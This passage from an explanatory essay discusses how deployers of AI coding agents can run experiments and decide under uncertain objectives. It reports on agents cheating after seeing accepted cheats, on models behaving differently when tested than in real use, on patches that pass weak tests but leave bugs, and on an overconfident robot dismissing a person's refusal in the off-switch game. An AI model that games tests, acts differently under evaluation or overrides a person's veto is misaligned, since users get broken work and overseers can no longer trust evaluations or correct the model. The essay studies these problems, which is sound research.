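In a switchback design, the whole deployment alternates between the two versions, for example by day and in random order, so they are never in use at the same time. However, one day's version may affect behaviour the next day. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting new sessions at each switch would therefore remove much of the carryover between agents, but it can't make users forget what they saw the day before.

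### Will the result hold elsewhere?

The results of an experiment on one group of users may not apply to another group, however large the sample. Deaton and Cartwright explain this with support factors, the conditions a cause needs in order to work. A television left on can burn down a house, but only if something else is wrong, such as the wiring. The average effect of a treatment is the same in two populations only if their support factors have the same average influence. For example, paying families to send their children to school has worked in many countries, but 29 estimates of the effect on attendance range from −8 to +38 percentage points.

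Here is how that might look for the coding agent. Showing people the changed code makes them 20 points more likely to reject a faulty patch if they can read the programming language, and has no effect if they can't. In a trial where 80% can read it, the average effect is 16 points. Among new customers of whom 20% can read it, the effect is 4 points. The deployer can predict the second figure from the trial by averaging over the new population:

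$$\text{effect}^* = \sum_z \text{effect}(z)\,P^*(z).$$

In this formula, $z$ is whether someone can read the language, and $P^*$ gives the share of each group among the new customers.

This is the simplest case of what Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim call transportability. Their theorems show which results from one population can be carried over to another, given a diagram of causes and effects that marks where the two populations may differ. Leaving a place unmarked assumes that the mechanism there is the same in both. The formula above would fail, for instance, if the new customers could read the language but were too busy to look. Deaton and Cartwright recommend the framework but caution that the trial itself can't justify these assumptions. They add that the framework excludes causes that determine one another simultaneously, such as supply, demand and price.

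Imbens, replying to Deaton and Cartwright's original article in *Comments On*, was more optimistic than they were about the growing use of randomised experiments and the quality of research based on them. Other commentators suggested that an analysis of many trials could predict the effect in a new setting of the same type. Deaton and Cartwright answered that one must first know which settings are of the same type, and that this takes the kind of causal knowledge trials are supposed to make unnecessary. They had earlier used Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that learns over many mornings to expect food from the farmer, until he kills it at Christmas.

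A deployer is better placed than most experimenters to generalize its results, because it can often randomly sample the users it will serve. Deaton and Cartwright accept that such a sample gives an unbiased estimate for the whole population, as long as giving the treatment to everyone doesn't change how it works. They also point out that some conclusions don't need to generalize beyond the sample. For example, if most sampled users reject patches that pass weak tests but leave the bug in place, that alone refutes the claim that all users care only about tests.

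Deliberately chosen tasks are a poor sample of ordinary work, so the approval rate on them can't be used to estimate approval in general. The deployer hopes to carry over the weights instead, which requires the invariance assumption.

### When an update arrives first

The agent may change before the experiment is over. An update halfway through the comparison of approval rates leaves 735 tasks per arm for each version of the agent, which cuts the power of each comparison from 80% to about 51%. If the update reaches both arms at the same time, the deployer can compare the arms separately before and after it. Pooling the two results gives a single effect only if the update didn't change that effect. If the update reaches one arm first, the measured difference between the arms includes the effect of the update.

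Freezing the model for participants avoids this, but only if the deployer controls the model or the supplier keeps the old version available. The frozen version may also be out of date by the time the results are ready. That matters a lot if the question was whether users like the agent, and less if it was what they want from any agent.

Ending an experiment on a date unrelated to its results only makes the estimates less precise. Stopping when the results look good is worse because it makes false positives more likely. If there is no real difference, a deployer who checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first difference that is significant at the 5% level will still report one about 14% of the time.

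Athey and Imbens describe a method that sets the speed of a staggered rollout and determines when to stop it based on the precision of the estimated effect, not its size. They tested it on real influenza records with a hypothetical vaccination campaign. The method reduced estimation error by 20% at a lower cost, and when the campaign could last more than seven months, it stopped in less than half the available time. They knew of no company that had used this exact method.

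### Behaviour that depends on being tested

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that observing a model in a finite set of interactions can fail to reveal whether it is aligned, meaning that it would follow the intended norms everywhere else too. Some possible models can behave differently depending on whether they are in a test. If two of these would act identically in every interaction the test includes but differently outside it, each possible test result has the same probability under both, so no behavioural test confined to those interactions can tell an evaluator which of the two it is observing.

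The proof follows almost immediately from the assumptions, mainly the assumption that behaviour inside the test is identical. The result is more worrying in practice when a model's behaviour can depend on whether it is being tested, because the model might then behave differently on the very same task once the test is over. Otherwise, an evaluator could hope that a model which behaves well on a wide range of tasks will do the same on similar tasks later.

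Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that testing is useless. Tests still find failures, and a good result narrows the possibilities to models that behave well under those conditions. A second result limits how different the behaviour can be. If a task is equally likely to be a test or real work, then

$$V\le\sqrt{2I},$$

where $I$ is the amount of information the model has about which one it is facing, in natural units, and $V$ is the largest possible gap between the two settings in the probability of any behaviour. With $I=0.005$, the gap is at most 10 percentage points, so something that happens in 1% of tests could happen in at most 11% of real tasks. The difficulty is that a deployer will rarely know $I$.

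This threatens experiments on what an agent pursues, where the agent's behaviour is the evidence, more than experiments on what people want. When an experiment is about what people want, the evidence is what users choose, and the deployer can prepare and check the patches in advance, so it doesn't matter whether the agent would have produced the same ones outside a test.

People can also act differently when they know that someone is studying them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. This is less of a concern when users choose patches for their own programs, because they have to use the result and the deployer can collect their choices during ordinary work. But if the agent produces the patches during the experiment, it may act differently then than it would afterwards. Users' choices between those patches still show something about what they want, but their satisfaction during the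 experiment may not predict their satisfaction later.

### Consent and harm

Experiments on users' ordinary work raise the question of permission. In *Please do not A/B test my workflow*, ramoz (March 2026) objected to A/B tests on AI tools as silent experimentation on users. In the online discussion, one commenter defended A/B tests in general but thought it unacceptable to make a language model much less effective for a test, as seemed to have happened. Another thought language models were a special case because their results are already hard to reproduce.

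A month later, some of Anthropic's web pages stopped listing its coding tool, Claude Code, as part of the Pro subscription. The company's head of growth said this was a test on around 2% of new sign-ups, according to Fortune (2026). heise online's *Anthropic is temporarily removing Claude Code from the Pro tariff* noted that the company had not said whether those 2% would still have access to the tool. Users had already noticed the change and were discussing it in blogs and on Reddit, so news of the test spread well beyond the people in it. This publicity upset customers and also caused a form of interference, because people outside the test may now expect to lose the tool.

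The law leaves companies considerable freedom to experiment. In the United States, the main federal rules on research with human subjects, the Common Rule, cover research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. A company that tests its own product with its own money usually falls outside them. This became widely known in 2014, after Facebook and researchers at Cornell University published an experiment that altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. The journal expressed concern about the lack of informed consent but acknowledged that the Common Rule did not bind Facebook.

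European data-protection law requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data in an experiment, which need not be consent, and to tell people about the use. The EU's AI Act generally requires informed consent for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they go on sale, and it lets participants withdraw at any time. A system that screens job applicants can count as high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent probably doesn't.

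If the deployer asks for consent before assigning conditions, both arms consist of volunteers and remain comparable, but the result may not apply to people who refused. Explaining everything in advance would also spoil some experiments, because users who know which patch contains the planted fault can no longer show whether they would have looked for it. The deployer can instead ask people to join a series of experiments, warn them that some patches will have deliberate faults, and explain each experiment when it ends.

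Medical researchers usually justify random assignment by uncertainty about which treatment is better. That argument works for two promising versions of an agent, but not for the task with weak tests, where the deployer knows that one patch leaves the bug in place. If 12% of users choose that patch, an experiment with 1,470 users leaves about 176 people with a broken program, while one with 12 users leaves one or two. Choosing a sharp contrast therefore reduces the harm as well as the size of the experiment. The deployer can prevent most of the remaining harm by recording each choice and then installing the patch that works.

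Other tasks, such as deleting live customer data, are too dangerous to stage even with consent. The deployer can run them on a copy of the system or ask people what they would want, but people may choose differently when nothing is at stake. The deployer can also try to infer what people want from safer tasks. This works only if the safer tasks involve the same kind of loss on a smaller scale, such as a file that takes ten minutes to recreate, and if people's dislike of losing data grows predictably from ten minutes' work to ten years' records.

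## What should an agent do while the objective is still uncertain?

An agent often has to act while several objectives still fit the evidence, because it usually starts work before the experiments are finished and some experiments are too slow or dangerous to run. It can take all of these objectives into account when choosing actions, instead of assuming that one is correct.

### Keep every objective that fits

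Economists call an unknown partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it down to a set of values rather than a single one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends making decisions with the whole set instead of picking one member because it is the simplest. Stronger assumptions shrink the set but make the conclusion less credible.

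For the coding agent, ordinary choices show that the weights on tests and repairs add up to 2. If the deployer assumes that neither weight is negative, the pairs from (2, 0) to (0, 2) remain. Assuming that repairs matter at least as much as tests removes half of these. Assuming that users care only about repairs leaves only (0, 2), but that answer comes from the assumption.

Whether the remaining set is small enough depends on the job. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* measures this with a number it calls uninformativeness,

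$$\min_x\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ L(r,x),$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the identified set and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. The number is 0 on an ordinary task and 2 on the task with weak tests. If a possible loss of 2 is too much, the deployer needs more evidence before it lets the agent do that job alone.

### Worst case, regret and expected value

Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a bug in an old, tangled module. The evidence doesn't show whether users mainly want code that is easy to extend or a program that stays stable. The agent can rewrite the module, make a minimal patch, or tidy only the function that contains the bug.

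| Action | Payoff if users want extensible code | Payoff if users want stability | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 10 | −10 | −10 | 14 | 0 |
| Patch | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Tidy | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Regret is again the shortfall from the best available action. Tidying falls short of the rewrite by 4 if users want extensible code, and short of the patch by 2 if they want stability. Its largest regret is 4, which is lower than the largest regret of any other action in the table. Tidying also has the highest average if the two objectives are equally likely.

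The worst-case rule, also called maximin, picks the action whose lowest payoff is highest. Here it ranks patching and tidying equally, although tidying gains 4 under one objective and loses only 2 under the other. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats the criticism that this rule is unreasonably pessimistic. The rule also depends on the overall level of payoffs under each objective, which choices can't reveal. Adding 5 to every payoff in the first column changes no decision under that objective, but it makes the worst-case rule pick the patch. Subtracting 5 makes it pick tidying.

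Such constants don't affect regret, because it uses only differences within a column, but adding another available action can. Suppose the agent could also lock the module against all future changes, which is worth −20 to users who want extensible code and 12 to those who want stability. This option raises the largest regret for tidying to 10 and leaves the patch's at 8, so the agent switches to the patch, even though it would never choose to lock the module.

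Maximising expected value avoids both problems but requires probabilities for the possible objectives. Tidying is best when the probability that users want extensible code is between 1/3 and 3/4, and the rewrite is best above that. If the deployer assumes 80% without good evidence, the agent will rewrite the module and may lose 14. As with the weights on tests and repairs, observing more ordinary choices won't correct the assumption.

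With many similar jobs, the agent can also mix its actions. If it rewrites the module in one randomly chosen job out of eight and tidies in the rest, its average regret is 3.5 under either objective. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) explains why randomising can improve on the best single action by this criterion, and why the identified set limits what any finite sample can achieve. In this example, no amount of ordinary data can guarantee an average regret below 3.5. A drawback of mixing, which the average doesn't show, is that users who want stability lose 14 whenever the agent rewrites their module.

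### Acting on the average reward

An agent can minimize its average loss over many candidate rewards by acting as if their average were the true reward. This works because a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards it collects. Lazzati and Metelli propose using this average, which they call the centroid, when an agent has seen people's behaviour in one environment and must act in another.

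It is difficult to decide which rewards to average over. The set that fits the observed behaviour is unbounded, since shaping terms can be arbitrarily large. A common solution is to allow only rewards between −1 and 1 and weight them equally. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has observed any behaviour. They instead limit the long-run value of each state and the gap between each action and the best one, which gives every policy they consider the same weight.

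For people who choose by softmax, the resulting average is, up to rescaling,

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s).$$

This is the reward that Rawat and Rust called trivial. It appears here because the unknown state values are as likely to be positive as negative, so they cancel in the average. If people never make mistakes, the centroid assigns 1 to the action they took in each state they visited and 0 to the other actions.

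The centroid leads to the best behaviour in the original environment if the model of how people choose is right, and the agent can estimate it from recorded behaviour alone. The worst-case alternative is generally hard to compute. However, the centroid can fail badly when actions change their effects. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a grid where the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction from before. Their agent tried to repeat the original actions, although someone who had pressed "right" to reach a square on the right would now want it to press "left". Similarly, a coding agent that had learned from developers who always asked for a test first would keep writing tests after it no longer needed them.

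### Learning from corrections

An agent can also narrow down the objective while it works, even if it has no say in which tasks arrive. Amin and colleagues study an agent that acts on each task and receives a correction whenever its loss exceeds a tolerance $\epsilon$. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, of candidate weights that contains the true ones:

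1. The agent takes the action that would be best if the centre of the ellipsoid were the true weights.
2. If the loss is more than $\epsilon$, a person shows the agent what they would have done.
3. The agent cuts the ellipsoid through its centre and discards the half that the correction rules out.
4. It encloses the remaining half in the smallest ellipsoid that fits around it.

To see why the cut is safe, let $c$ be the centre, $\theta^*$ the true weights and $R$ the known extra reward for the task. Let $x$ and $x^*$ be the features that result from the agent's action and the person's. The agent thought its own action was at least as good, so $(c+R)\cdot(x^*-x)\le 0$. The correction means that $(\theta^*+R)\cdot(x^*-x)>\epsilon$. Subtracting the first from the second gives

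$$(\theta^*-c)\cdot(x^*-x)>\epsilon,$$

so the true weights are in the half that the agent keeps.

Suppose the centre puts 0.5 on tests and 0.3 on repairs. On the task with weak tests, the agent submits the patch that only passes the tests, and the user replaces it with the one that fixes the bug. The agent then discards all weights that put tests more than 0.2 above repairs. The correction shows that repairs matter more than tests, but the weaker cut is enough for the proof.

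Enclosing the remaining half in a new ellipsoid adds back much of the volume. Each correction is sure to remove only about 12% of the volume with three features and 0.5% with 100. But the volume can't shrink forever, because no cut removes candidates whose weights are all within $\epsilon/2$ of the true ones. If each weight is between −1 and 1, and the sizes of an action's features add up to at most 1, the number of mistakes is at most

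$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}=O\!\left(d^2\log\frac d\epsilon\right).$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, this allows up to 101 mistakes for three features and about 121,000 for 100, however many tasks arrive.

Amin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm must make on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ mistakes in the worst case. An opponent can force these mistakes by testing one weight at a time, setting the task reward so that the right answer depends on whether that weight is in the upper or lower half of its remaining range. If the true weights are random, the agent errs half the time whatever it does. With 100 features, it makes about 50 mistakes each time the uncertainty halves. An experimenter who can choose the tasks freely avoids this, since a single demonstration can then provide information about every weight at once.

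The bound holds only if the people watching check every task, notice every loss above $\epsilon$ and respond with the best behaviour. A user who sees only that the tests passed may later suffer from a bug they missed, although Amin and colleagues suggest that a flaw nobody notices shouldn't count as a mistake. A wrong correction is worse because it can remove the true weights from the ellipsoid, which voids the guarantee.

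People also usually demonstrate one sequence of actions rather than a whole policy. Amin and colleagues ask the person to start from the state where the agent went wrong, because a fresh attempt might never reach that state. The agent then averages several corrections before each cut to reduce the effect of chance. This multiplies the bound by roughly $1/\epsilon^2$, or 100 when $\epsilon=0.1$.

Even a small number of mistakes may be too many. The bound counts mistakes without weighing them, so deleting a customer's records counts the same as an untidy patch. If people review each plan before the agent carries it out, a mistake wastes only their time, but if they review the work afterwards, the mistake has already caused harm. The bound also allows any number of losses just below $\epsilon$, and it doesn't establish when the last mistake will happen. An agent could complete 10,000 ordinary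 tasks without a correction and then fail on the first one with weak tests, so the deployer can't safely end supervision just because corrections have stopped.

### What is an experiment worth?

In the example of the old module, an agent that knew the objective would earn 10 by rewriting if users wanted extensible code and 4 by patching if they wanted stability. If the two objectives are equally likely, it would earn 7 on average, compared with 4 from tidying. Knowing the objective is therefore worth 3 per job, and no experiment can be worth more. If the answer applies to 1,000 similar jobs, the limit is 3,000.

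Information has no value for a decision it can't change. For example, if a survey would move the probability of the first objective from 50% to either 40% or 60%, tidying would still be the best action in both cases.

A more informative experiment might show one user a choice whose answer points to the right objective 88% of the time. The agent would then rewrite or patch according to the answer, for an average payoff of 5.68, which is 1.68 more than without the choice. Further choices add less, so the deployer needs a stopping rule. Suppose each choice reduces the payoff by 0.6. The best rule is then to stop and have the agent patch if the first answer points to stability. If it points to extensible code, the deployer should ask a second user, because a mistaken rewrite would reduce the payoff so much. The agent rewrites if the second user agrees; otherwise the odds are even again and the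 process starts over.

Ordinary significance tests ignore these losses. The deployer that wanted to detect a rise in approval from 60% to 65% ran 1,470 tasks with each version of its agent. If it keeps the old version unless the new one is better by a statistically significant margin, it will miss the improvement 20% of the time. If it adopts whichever version did better, it will choose wrongly 0.3% of the time. With 147 tasks per version, this second rule would choose wrongly 19% of the time, for an average loss of 0.9 percentage points of approval. Manski prefers to judge a rule by this kind of average loss, which is the chance of a wrong choice multiplied by the loss it causes. A deployer may still want stronger evidence before switching if the change is expensive or hard to reverse.

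The calculation is different when the experiment's results may not apply to the people the agent will serve, for instance because the participants were volunteers. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of decision rules, a decision maker who wants to minimise the largest regret should follow the result as usual if the possible gap between the two groups is small compared with sampling error. If the gap is larger, they should randomise, and if it is very large, they should choose as if there were no data.

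### Experiments designed for a decision

Most experimental designs aim to estimate every effect precisely, including effects that matter little for the choice at hand. *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (Higbee, 2025) uses a pilot study to find which policies are still serious candidates, then designs the main experiment to choose between them.

Higbee applied this to Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid families to keep children in school. The goal was to choose payments for each grade and sex that would raise secondary-school completion and reduce the gap between boys and girls, within a fixed budget. In a pilot sample of 500 children, payments appeared to do more in later grades than in earlier ones. Higbee's design therefore offers no payments in primary school and large ones in secondary school, where it treats 67% of boys and 77% of girls. Higbee estimates that this design needs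 60% fewer observations than the original experiment to find equally good policies.

The estimates also show when to stop enlarging the sample. With equal weight on completion and equality, raising the main sample from 500 to 1,000 children reduces expected regret by 2.66 units, while raising it from 3,500 to 4,000 reduces regret by only 0.14. These figures come from a model of how families choose, so they depend on that model being right.

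Suppose the coding agent's deployer only has to decide how large patches may be. The deployer then needs to know how users trade patch size against repairs, and can leave the weight on passing tests uncertain if learning it wouldn't change the limit. But Higbee's method requires pilot data that identify the model. If tests and repairs are confounded in the log, the deployer would first need a task that separates them. The method also requires policies with diminishing returns, which suits a limit on patch size better than a single yes-or-no decision for everyone.

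### When to ask a person

Asking the user may take less effort than running an experiment. The coding agent can tell the user that it plans to rewrite the module, then make the minimal patch instead if the user objects. If users object exactly when they want stability, the agent gets the full 7 on average, so asking is worthwhile whenever the interruption reduces that by less than 3. An experiment takes longer to set up, but its results can guide many jobs, and it can reveal preferences that people can't describe.

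*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes asking and teaching part of the problem. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a game in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. Researchers call such problems assistance games. In Malik and colleagues' solutions, the person acts in ways that teach the robot, and the robot interprets those actions as teaching. But Amin and colleagues point out that the original game has a single environment, so the reward can remain ambiguous.

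Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a simple assistance game to show why uncertainty gives a robot reason to ask. The robot has a plan worth $U$ to a person but doesn't know $U$. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the plan and let the person decide. A person who always decides correctly allows the plan only when $U$ is positive, so

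$$E[\max(U,0)]\ge\max(E[U],0).$$

The left side is the robot's expected utility if it asks, and the right side is the highest expected utility it can get without asking. If $U$ is equally likely to be 10 or −10, the two sides are 5 and 0. The advantage of asking shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and disappears when it is sure.

If people make mistakes, asking can be worse than acting alone. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the plan is worth 10 rather than −10, so acting alone is worth 8 on average. If it thinks the person decides correctly 80% of the time, asking is worth only 7. Here the robot prefers asking only if it thinks the person is right more often than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

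But the robot's beliefs may be wrong. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan, and thinks people are right 90% of the time, will conclude there is a 92% chance that a person who refuses the plan is mistaken. An overconfident robot therefore has little reason to ask and will probably dismiss the answer. It may also never have considered the true objective, in which case no answer can lead it to that objective. Manski points out more generally that decision theory covers only the possibilities the decision maker has listed.

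*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs about the plan and about people's mistakes, replacing the assumptions of normally distributed beliefs and softmax mistakes, which it describes as unrealistic. The prediction is more general, but the robot still acts on its own beliefs, which may be wrong. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot learns from the preferences an imperfectly rational person reports, so what it learns still depends on its model of that person. For irreversible actions, such as deleting live customer data, the deployer can require approval from a competent person even when the agent calculates that asking isn't worthwhile.
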